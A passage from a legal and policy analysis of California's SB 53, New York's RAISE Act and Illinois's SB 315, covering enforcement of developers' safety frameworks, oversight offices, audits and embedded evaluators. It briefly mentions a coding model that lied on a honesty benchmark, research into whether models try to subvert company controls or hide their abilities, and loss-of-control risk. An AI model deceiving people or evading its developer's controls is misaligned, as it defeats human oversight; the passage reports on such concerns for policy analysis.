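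OpenAI had already given this interpretation in a system card note, where it said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It acknowledged that readers could take the framework to require the safeguards for any internal use of a model with High cybersecurity capability, regardless of the model's autonomy, and said it would make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions.

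Well before the dispute, at least one outside reader had understood the framework much as the Midas Project did. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on LessWrong, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cybersecurity capability when a company uses a model internally on a large scale. The post qualified this with "probably," which slightly supports OpenAI's claim that the wording is ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me."

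If the Midas Project's reading is right, the system card would be useful evidence for the state. In it, OpenAI wrote that it reviewed the model's internal activity only after the fact, and that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal deployment risks. OpenAI still thought the monitoring suggested the model had a low propensity for misalignment.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the state could question whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. The system card also reports that US government testers saw GPT-5.3-Codex make progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours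 of analysis. OpenAI could reply that persistence on an assigned task doesn't show that a model could carry out a long plan of its own against its developer.

The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI safety laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have announced a penalty case over GPT-5.3-Codex.

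### How vague wording would affect a case

The attorney general would have to show that the framework contained a duty, that the duty covered this model, and that OpenAI failed to perform it. The ambiguity affects the first point, and no court has decided how to read an unclear safety framework under SB 53.

Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and the attorney general could argue for the same approach here. The law also directs courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes. OpenAI could respond that a company needs fair notice of what will bring a penalty. That argument is weaker when the company chose the words, but a judge might still hesitate to penalize it for following a plausible reading. The Midas Project's reading looks more natural, given OpenAI's description of the wording, but the state could still lose.

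OpenAI described the note in the system card as an explanation of what the framework already meant. If that is right, the original wording still governed. If the note materially changed the framework, OpenAI had 30 days to publish the modified framework with a justification.

A claim that OpenAI made a false statement about its compliance would probably be harder to win. When it released the model, the company disclosed its interpretation and its lack of good autonomy tests, which would help it argue that its statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

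Promises that depend on the company's own judgment are even harder to enforce. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. If the review never happened, the attorney general could easily prove it, but would struggle to prove that leadership's decision was so wrong that it broke the framework.

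Even when a framework sets a numerical limit, a company can dispute which models it covers. According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI adopted a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. This happened before SB 53 took effect, but a company could make the same argument today if its framework didn't clearly state which models a limit covers.

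### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to address specific regulatory duties. Under it, OpenAI assesses each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It then assigns the model one of three risk tiers in each category.

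By September the Midas Project was alleging at least three more violations. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) found no such tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not assess loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance, and said the newer document explains how its existing practices align with regulatory requirements.

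This allegation is easier to test than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI either assigned the tiers or it didn't. If it never assigned them, it apparently failed to follow its framework. If it assigned them privately, it may have violated its duty to summarize the results of risk assessments made under the framework in its transparency reports. OpenAI's best defense may be that its assessments under the older policy served the same purpose, but that argument would be hard to sustain for loss of control if the older policy doesn't cover it.

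The maximum penalty again depends on how violations are counted. If a court counted one violation for each of the three releases with incomplete assessments, the maximum would be $3 million. If it counted each missing tier separately, there would be 12 violations and a maximum of $12 million. OpenAI could try to reduce the number of violations by arguing that harmful manipulation falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

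California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. However, the caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53's penalty clause.

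## The RAISE Act: New York's oversight office and its powers

The RAISE Act lets New York's attorney general seek penalties on the same four grounds as SB 53, including a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. Unlike SB 53, it also creates an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS) that registers developers, charges them for its costs and can write rules. It is unclear how far those rules could go, including whether they could let the office inspect developers or bring back the annual outside audit that legislators removed from the bill in June 2025.

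### How the text changed

The bill went through four main versions.

| Version | Date | Annual outside audit | Maximum penalty, first and later violations | Injunctions | DFS office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Assembly bill (A6453) | March 2025 | Yes | 5% and 15% of computing cost | Yes | No |
| Senate print S6953-A | June 3, 2025 | Yes | $10 million and $30 million | Yes | No |
| Senate print S6953-B, which Hochul signed in December | June 9, 2025 | No | $10 million and $30 million | Yes | No |
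| Amendments (S8828, chapter 96 of 2026), the final law | Signed March 27, 2026 | No | $1 million and $3 million | No | Yes |

The first Assembly bill would have required yearly audits that closely resembled those in SB 1047. They would have started when the law took effect or 90 days after a company first qualified as a large developer. Unlike SB 1047, the bill did not require any agency to write rules for auditors.

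The New York State Senate's text of the June 3 print still includes the audit. Open States, a site that tracks legislation, dates the print without the audit to June 9 and its passage to June 12, so the full legislature never passed a version with the audit.

The June 9 print also dropped protections for employees who report dangers. It removed the earlier requirement that a company's safety framework be specific enough for an outsider, such as a future auditor, to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it.

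Some legal summaries are misleading about the audit. Mondaq's *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill* (2025) advised companies that June to "identify qualified auditors," although the bill that passed didn't require any. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* says developers must audit their safety protocols and the attorney general may seek injunctions. It describes incidents in the terms of the text Hochul signed in December 2025, which did allow injunctions but required only an annual review by the developer itself. That review may be what the summary calls an audit.

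The way New York enacted the law helps explain the confusion. Hochul signed the June text on December 19, 2025, on the condition that the legislature later pass the agreed amendments, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. For the next three months, the enacted law differed from the amended version expected to follow. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) mixed the two, listing the June text's $100 million computing threshold alongside a DFS office that did not yet exist in law.

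### The smaller penalties

The first Assembly bill set maximum penalties at 5 and 15 percent of the total cost of the computing used to train a company's frontier models. The company would have reported that cost itself, along with its audit. In June 2025, fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million replaced the percentages. The change made no difference for a developer that had spent $200 million on that computing, but for one that had spent $2 billion, it lowered the maximums from $100 million and $300 million.

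The 2026 amendments cut those amounts by 90 percent and replaced some of the developers' duties. The June text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), prohibited a developer from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also required appropriate safeguards against such a risk. The final law has neither duty, so a company that follows a weak framework and is honest about it can release a dangerous model without breaking the RAISE Act.

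In exchange, the final law expressly penalizes developers that don't follow their written protocols. The June text required a developer to "implement" its protocol, so the attorney general could have argued that ignoring it was a violation. The final law's terms are the same as SB 53's, except that New York's maximum penalty rises to $3 million for each later violation.

### Registration, fees and reports

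A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with the DFS office and paid its share of the office's costs. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders can see which have not.

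The statement identifies the company, its addresses and its owners. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must name only owners of at least 50 percent, and many public companies have none. A developer that goes public may therefore have much less to disclose. Each developer must also name three contacts to receive inquiries from the office and other government bodies.

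This resembles a license, but the act gives the office no express power to reject a properly completed statement, attach conditions to it or revoke it because a company's safety practices are poor.

DFS divides the cost of administering the act among the large frontier developers "in pro rata shares." The act doesn't specify how to calculate the shares, such as by revenue or number of models, and doesn't cap the total. Because the developers fund it, the office could hire expensive technical staff without competing for general tax revenue. But with only a few companies sharing the cost, each would have a strong interest in keeping the office small.

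Developers send the office their incident reports, generally within 72 hours, and their confidential summaries of risks from internal use. The office must review developers' incident reports and may review those from the public. It can forward the reports and summaries to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general where appropriate. The June 2025 text would have required developers to report incidents directly to the attorney general.

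The office's power to share reports could also matter outside New York. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposed that the state use an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel to its counterparts elsewhere. Under the act, New York's public records law does not apply to reports that the office forwards to other government bodies, but another state's law might determine whether that state's copy stays secret.

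The office may also accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of New York's, if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. Starting in 2028, it must publish an annual report containing anonymized incident information and any recommended changes to the act.

### Who can punish what

The office can impose penalties without going to court, but only for failures connected with registration and fees, and only after giving the company notice and a hearing. The attorney general must sue to obtain penalties, but can do so over much more serious conduct.

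| Conduct by a large frontier developer | What the DFS office can impose | What the attorney general can seek under the act |
|---|---|---|
| No current disclosure statement | $1,000 a day | Probably a civil penalty |
| False information in the disclosure statement | $1,000 a day until corrected | Possibly a civil penalty |
| Unpaid share of the office's costs | An amount equal to what it owes | Nothing express |
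| Missing or deficient framework, transparency report or internal-use summary | Nothing | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Unreported critical safety incident | Nothing | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Materially false statement about catastrophic risk or compliance | Nothing | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Departure from its own safety framework | Nothing | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

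The first row is uncertain because the attorney general's penalty clause covers any "compliant document" that the act requires a developer to publish or transmit. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) interprets this to include the disclosure statement, which seems right. The attorney general's penalty would then be the larger threat, since a developer that did not file for a full year would owe the office only $365,000, not counting fees.

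The office's penalty applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure, but the act never defines that term, though it does define "large frontier developer" and "frontier model." A court would probably overlook this small drafting problem because the surrounding text makes the meaning fairly clear.

The final law has no clause allowing the attorney general to seek an injunction against a developer. It preserves remedies under existing law, including Executive Law 63(12), the state's general statute against repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. Private parties cannot sue under the act.

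### Documents, inspections and outside reviews

DFS's authority to examine banks and insurers comes from the financial laws that govern them. The legislature put the RAISE Act in the General Business Law, and training an AI model does not by itself make a company a financial institution. The office can therefore examine an AI developer only if the act itself gives it that power.

The final text published by the New York State Senate does not expressly authorize the office to issue subpoenas, enter a developer's premises, question its staff under oath or order an outside review. The closest provision requires developers to name contacts for inquiries. This implies that the office will ask questions, but the act sets no deadline for answering them and no penalty for refusing.

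The rulemaking clause authorizes the office to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed." It also allows the office to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. Its examples are requirements to provide information after a critical safety incident, share plans and protocols, and send safety frameworks to the office.

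#### The broad reading

Supporters of a strong office can point to the phrase "including but not limited to" before the examples, which lets the office require other information as well. The act also lets the office require disclosure statements to contain more than the listed items. Davis Wright Tremaine described the amended law as giving DFS "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority."

The office could also argue that it cannot implement the act without a way to check what developers tell it. A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. A rule requiring the developer to keep records of the tests it promised and send them to the office on request would arguably implement the duty to comply. The office could similarly justify an outside review as a source of reliable information for the reports that the act already requires.

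The choice of DFS slightly supports this argument. Legislators put the office in an agency with long experience of supervising complicated companies, rather than one that mainly collects forms. They also made the industry pay for the office, as banks pay for their supervision.

#### The narrow reading

A developer would answer that every example in the rulemaking clause involves giving information to the office or the public, which is very different from letting examiners into a laboratory or paying an auditor to inspect one. The clause also provides that the office "may consider" these requirements, which is a strange way to grant sweeping power.

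The history of the audit strengthens the developer's position. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down indoor smoking rules that a state health council had adopted under a very general mandate. The court objected that the council had made its own policy trade-offs, without legislative guidance, on an issue that legislators had repeatedly tried and failed to settle. A developer could say the same of an audit rule, because the office would have to decide, with no guidance from the act, who may audit, how often, at what cost and with what access to trade secrets.

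The comparison is imperfect because legislators agreed on a frontier AI law and expressly gave the office power over reporting. The bill's sponsors also dropped the audit before either chamber voted on it, so it is unclear whether a majority opposed it. Still, a court would notice that earlier drafts set out an audit in detail and that the final law does not mention one.

In May 2026 Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, introduced a bill to add annual outside verification. Under the text posted by the New York State Senate (2026), a verifier would check whether:

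- the developer had complied with its framework
- any part of the framework was too unclear to assess
- the developer's redactions were lawful
- its public and official statements were consistent with the verifier's findings

Developers could not make a verifier's payment depend on the result, and neither could have a financial stake in the other. The office would set up an accreditation system by July 2028, and from 2029 developers could use only accredited verifiers. The office and the attorney general could inspect the full report on request, and the verifier would have to publish a summary within 60 days of finishing the report.

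The bill suggests that the act's sponsor thought New York needed legislation to get an audit, since it would seem largely unnecessary if the office could already do all this by rule. That inference is limited because legislators sometimes propose bills to settle a doubtful point, and this one would make verification mandatory instead of leaving it to the office's discretion. The bill went to committee and has not become law.

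#### Which reading is stronger for each power

The broad reading is fairly persuasive for documents. The office could probably require every large developer to send its framework, a fuller account of any outside testing, and a follow-up report after an incident. It might also obtain an unredacted framework, since the act's redaction clause applies when a developer publishes a document, and sending a copy privately to a regulator isn't publishing it. Developers must also keep the unredacted information for five years, which would be less useful if no authority could ask for it.

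A rule about documents would also be easier to enforce. If a developer failed to send a document the rule required, the attorney general could argue that it was "required to be published or transmitted under this article" and seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The developer might reply that this phrase covers only documents named in the act, but the act authorizes the office to add reporting requirements, which would have little effect without a penalty.

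An open-ended demand for internal emails or model weights would be much harder to defend as a reporting requirement because it would look more like a subpoena, which the act doesn't provide for. The attorney general has separate investigative powers and could seek such material in an investigation or lawsuit.

On-site examination has the weakest basis in the act, which has no wording that suggests it and sets no penalty for refusing entry. A developer could still invite examiners in, perhaps to avoid a dispute.

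A rule requiring every developer to hire an outside reviewer would also probably fail, because the audit requirement was removed. The office would have a stronger legal basis for requiring developers to disclose who had reviewed their models, what access the reviewers had and whether the developer limited what they could publish. Developers with no outside reviewer would have to say so, which might persuade some to hire one.

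### The office and the attorney general's unit in late 2026

DFS named the new office the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. On September 21, 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the office was just getting its first full-time employee. An office of that size couldn't examine several of the world's largest AI companies, even without legal obstacles. It could collect and read their filings, and it can fund growth by charging developers.

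Hochul also told reporters that the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch." DIGIT would struggle to impose one by rule, because a shutdown mechanism is a technical safeguard, not a report, and the final law lets developers choose their own safeguards.

WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported that registration would start in November, and DIGIT opened its portal on November 10. Large frontier developers have until January 1, 2027, to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

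As of early December, DIGIT does not appear to have published any proposed or final regulations under the act. New York agencies must normally allow at least 60 days for public comment, so an ordinary rule proposed now could not be final by January 1. The office could adopt an emergency rule, but it would have to justify the urgency. At first, developers will probably have only the statute and the registration form to work from.

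On November 17 Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit called ASSET to enforce the state's AI laws. The unit will cover much more than the RAISE Act. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026), from the local news site FingerLakes1.com, lists digital scams, privacy threats and, from June 2027, new protections for children who use chatbots. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) adds that the unit will investigate potential harms and help develop policy. Scams and chatbots are likely to produce many more complaints than catastrophic risk, so the unit's attention to frontier developers will depend partly on its staffing and priorities.

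ASSET will also need a way to learn about violations that don't appear in the reports DIGIT can refer to it. According to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), James invited AI workers in September to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure online portal, anonymously if they wished. The final RAISE Act contains no employee protections, so a worker who suffered retaliation would have to rely on New York's general whistleblower law.

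The law could change again soon. In late November, Hochul said AI regulation would be a key topic of her next State of the State address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*). The address would be an obvious occasion to propose outside verification or clearer inspection powers for DIGIT.

### The hypothetical developer under the RAISE Act

If in 2027 the hypothetical developer with $2 billion in revenue made its two untested releases and falsely claimed compliance, the attorney general could seek penalties under the RAISE Act without showing that anyone was harmed.

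The act doesn't define a violation or a "subsequent" one. The table assumes that every violation after the first counts as subsequent, even if the state includes them all in one lawsuit.

| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum under SB 53 | Maximum under the RAISE Act | RAISE Act maximum as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole episode | 1 | $1 million | $1 million | 0.05% |
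| Each release without the promised testing | 2 | $2 million | $4 million | 0.20% |
| Each release, plus the false claim | 3 | $3 million | $7 million | 0.35% |
| The same, plus a deficient transparency report for each release | 5 | $5 million | $13 million | 0.65% |

The developer would argue that a violation is "subsequent" only if it happens after a court has found an earlier one, because the higher amount is meant for companies that have already had a warning. If the court agreed, the $3 million maximum would not apply in this first case. The attorney general would answer that the word means "later" and that the legislature could have required a prior judgment if it had wanted one.

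If the violations are counted as three, which is the more natural count, the maximum penalty is $7 million. The text Hochul signed in December 2025 would have allowed $70 million, or 3.5 percent of the company's revenue. It would also have let the attorney general ask a court to order the missing tests before a third release. Under the final law, the state would need another statute to support that order.

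DIGIT could do little on its own. If the company had registered accurately and paid its fees, the office could not fine it. DIGIT could ask the company's contact for the test results, but the act sets no penalty for ignoring the request. The quarterly summaries probably wouldn't reveal the problem either, because they cover risks from using models internally, not testing before a public release.

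A modest reporting rule could change this. Suppose DIGIT had required developers to send it, within 30 days of each release, the results of any outside test their frameworks promised. The company would have had nothing to send after the first release, and DIGIT could have referred the omission to the attorney general, possibly before the second release.

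## Illinois's annual independent audit, and the four texts compared

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it is following its own safety framework. California and New York each considered such audits but dropped them. Shortly before Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, SB 315, the law firm Akerman noted that neither of those states had a clear way to verify that a developer was keeping the commitments in its framework. SB 315 passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

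### How the audit works

The text passed by the Illinois General Assembly requires a large frontier developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit." The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first findings may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

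The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the act, which sets rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use, false statements and redactions.

The audit clause covers only "the requirements of this Section," and the duties to report critical safety incidents, register with the state and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor might still discover a concealed incident, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, and the auditor checks whether the developer followed it. Two law firm summaries, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) and *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026), describe a broader audit that covers compliance with the whole act.

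#### Who may be an auditor

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence," including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify if it had already worked with such specialists. No state office approves or accredits auditors.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but it can't make the payment depend on the result. The act doesn't define "financial interest." Owning shares in the developer would clearly count, but a large consulting contract might not. The act also doesn't expressly stop an auditor from checking safety tests it helped design, or limit how many consecutive years it can audit the same developer. The auditor must list its staff's conflicts of interest in its report.

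#### What the auditor sees and writes

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. The developer may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises and forbidding copying or note-taking.

The access clause covers "materials" and doesn't expressly give the auditor a right to interview employees or test a model. But the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real power. Documents alone would rarely show that, so an auditor could argue that interviews are necessary.

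In its report, the auditor says whether the developer has "substantially complied," explains any material deviations and recommends improvements. It also describes its methods and the information it reviewed, and the lead auditor signs to certify the results. The act doesn't define "substantially" or "material," so auditors will have some discretion over which lapses to report.

#### What the public and the state receive

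Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers much of the act. It must keep the unredacted version for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

Illinois has narrower access to the audit report than SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general, who could have read the unredacted report on request. The two Illinois offices can also request the report, but the developer may redact it on the same grounds as it may redact the documents it publishes.

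Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from public records requests if the state has them. Legislators therefore seem to have expected that the state would sometimes obtain them, most likely through an investigation or lawsuit.

### What follows from an adverse finding

An adverse finding has no automatic consequences. The auditor can't fine the developer or delay a release, and the act doesn't require the developer to adopt the auditor's recommendations. The attorney general would still have to prove a violation in court, where the developer could dispute the auditor's interpretation of its framework.

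But the finding would give the attorney general a signed account of what went wrong, which is a strong starting point. It would also make later claims of full compliance riskier, because a developer that had read an adverse report would struggle to show that it made them in good faith.

The maximum penalties are the same as in New York, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for them. A developer can be penalized on the same grounds as in New York and California, and also for failing to have the audit done. A developer that hired an auditor with a forbidden financial interest, or withheld necessary materials, would probably violate the audit requirement, because the audit wouldn't meet the act's terms. The act has no penalty for a dishonest auditor.

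Skipping the audit would give the attorney general an obvious reason to investigate, since everyone would notice the missing report. That could deter a company with something to hide, even if the maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation might not.

#### Whether the attorney general can seek more than money

SB 315 doesn't expressly authorize injunctions, but it preserves remedies under existing law. The most useful are probably those in the Illinois Consumer Fraud and Deceptive Business Practices Act, which lets the attorney general ask a court to stop an unfair or deceptive business practice. The court can also order restitution or appoint a receiver.

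A false claim that outside experts had tested a model could be a deceptive practice. A missed test would be harder to challenge under that statute if the company had said nothing about it afterward. The attorney general could argue that the published framework was a promise to customers. The developer would answer that the capped penalty was meant to be the only remedy for violating a framework, though the clause preserving other remedies weakens that defense. No court has considered the question because SB 315 isn't yet in force.

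#### Registration, whistleblowers and federal standards

Illinois's emergency management agency has the same limited power as New York's DFS office to impose penalties over registration and fees. But Illinois requires developers to renew their disclosure statements every year, compared with every two years in New York.

Unlike the RAISE Act, SB 315 protects whistleblowers. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report violations to the attorney general, including through an existing hotline for workplace complaints. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These employees could tell the state about problems an auditor missed or the developer redacted.

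A developer may comply with a designated federal standard in place of the Illinois requirements, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits. Latham & Watkins notes that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 setting up a government review of new frontier models, but that review is voluntary, so it wouldn't meet this condition.

### Following a framework versus having a good one

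SB 315 requires an auditor to check only whether a developer followed its framework, not whether the framework is adequate to prevent a catastrophe. The auditor can report that a framework omits one of the ten required topics, but a developer can cover a topic badly and still comply, because the act only requires it to describe its approach to each topic.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has done something closer to an adequacy review, in which the reviewer can conclude that a company followed all its procedures and still got the risk wrong. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included an argument about the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and published its opinion. It also published an updated review covering changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version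 of the report.

The difference matters for the hypothetical developer with $2 billion in annual revenue, which promised outside testing before each release, skipped it twice and claimed to have complied. A compliance auditor would report the missed tests and the false claim as material deviations. But suppose the developer released the two models in March and September 2028. If the auditor finished in January 2029 and the developer took the full 30 days to publish, the public might not learn about the first missed test until about 11 months after the March release.

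The table compares the two kinds of review in this case and in some variations on it.

| What the developer does | Compliance audit | Adequacy review |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the outside tests it promised | Catches it | Probably catches it, because the evidence is missing |
| Gives outside testers one afternoon, after promising only "a test" | Probably misses it | Catches it |
| Promises no outside testing | Misses it | Catches it |
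| Sets its danger threshold so high that a model useful for making a pathogen passes | Misses it | Catches it if the reviewer has the right expertise |
| Writes a good framework but ignores its security rules | Catches it | May miss it if the reviewer studies only the framework |

An adequacy review would catch more of the serious problems, but its findings would have less legal force because none of the three states penalizes a developer simply for having a weak framework. Under SB 315, the hypothetical developer would face up to $7 million in penalties for the two missed tests and the false claim, the same maximum as under the RAISE Act. If it also skipped the audit, the maximum would be $10 million, or 0.5% of its annual revenue.

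### The access that Anthropic and OpenAI gave evaluators

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their companies, well before any law required an audit. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, makes the main case for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that checking a finished model shortly before release could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

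Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives evaluators more than the Illinois act guarantees auditors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied six METR employees with equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

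Those redactions can still remove a lot of evidence. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

OpenAI's program is more limited. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access." OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organizations to delay publication.

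The first projects are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six spending four months at OpenAI to investigate whether models try to subvert the company's controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests detect behavior such as deception.

Safety researchers told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that this fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI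 replied that evaluators can ask to speak with other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This is valuable because readers can't judge a favorable finding without knowing what the evaluators weren't allowed to see. The Illinois act has a weaker safeguard. Auditors must describe the information they reviewed, but they don't have to say what the developer refused to show them.

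All of this access is voluntary, and contracts set its limits. Both companies have cited the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything, though he welcomed the program and thought it fell short of Altman's promise. Ending the arrangement would not by itself violate any of the three state laws. A developer that promised the access in its safety framework would have a legal duty to provide it, at least until it changed the framework.

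### The debate over mandatory audits

#### Standards

The most common objection is that auditors have no settled standards to apply. SB 315 requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," but in the United States that phrase usually refers to the accounting profession's standards for auditing financial statements, which don't cover how to test whether a model is hiding its abilities. The act also doesn't direct any agency to write audit rules, which SB 1047 would have done.

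OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, and Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are none for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about the science of evaluation and the evaluators' independence. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has argued that access isn't enough without expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes.

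This objection is stronger against adequacy reviews than against Illinois's audit, which mostly checks whether a company kept its promises. Vague promises are a bigger problem for that audit, because two competent auditors could disagree about whether a company kept one. Unlike California's July 2025 draft and New York's pending verification bill, SB 315 doesn't require auditors to identify unclear parts of a framework, though an auditor could do so in its recommendations.

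#### Finding qualified auditors

Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or the independence that the act requires. The shortage may ease, because the audit requirement starts almost 18 months after the act's signing and only a handful of companies will need audits. Latham & Watkins suggests that cybersecurity auditors could develop the necessary expertise, and Levi and colleagues suggest that developers try a practice audit first.

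Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation, including by training evaluators. This could increase the number of auditors but make it harder to tell which ones are independent. If Accenture later wanted to audit Anthropic under the Illinois act, the two companies would have to decide whether their partnership amounted to a financial interest.

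#### Who pays

An auditor that wants the developer's business again next year has a reason to be lenient. The ban on payments that depend on the result doesn't remove this incentive, because the developer can hire a different auditor. Public companies also pay their own financial auditors, but federal authorities can inspect those auditors and punish them for bad work. SB 315 provides no similar oversight of AI auditors.

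Anthropic has acknowledged the problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Illinois could adopt pooled funding fairly easily, because SB 315 already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the act. The legislature could expand that charge to pay for audits and let the state choose the auditors. An auditor would then no longer depend on the company for its next contract. This wouldn't guarantee independence, since even monitors approved by regulators have had conflicts of interest.

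#### Protecting secrets

Developers worry that audits will expose trade secrets or details that would help someone steal a model. SB 315's security rules, redactions and exemptions from public records requests largely address this concern.

A more serious risk may be that these protections hide too much. An auditor who can't take notes will have trouble documenting a complicated violation, and a developer could redact an embarrassing finding and call it a trade secret. The attorney general could challenge improper redactions but would struggle to identify them without the full text.

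The timing of publication is also in dispute. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants companies to have time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. That is reasonable for a security weakness that criminals could exploit. A finding that a company skipped a test gives less reason to wait, because publishing it helps nobody attack the model. SB 315 gives developers 30 days after they receive the audit report, whatever the finding.

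### The four texts compared

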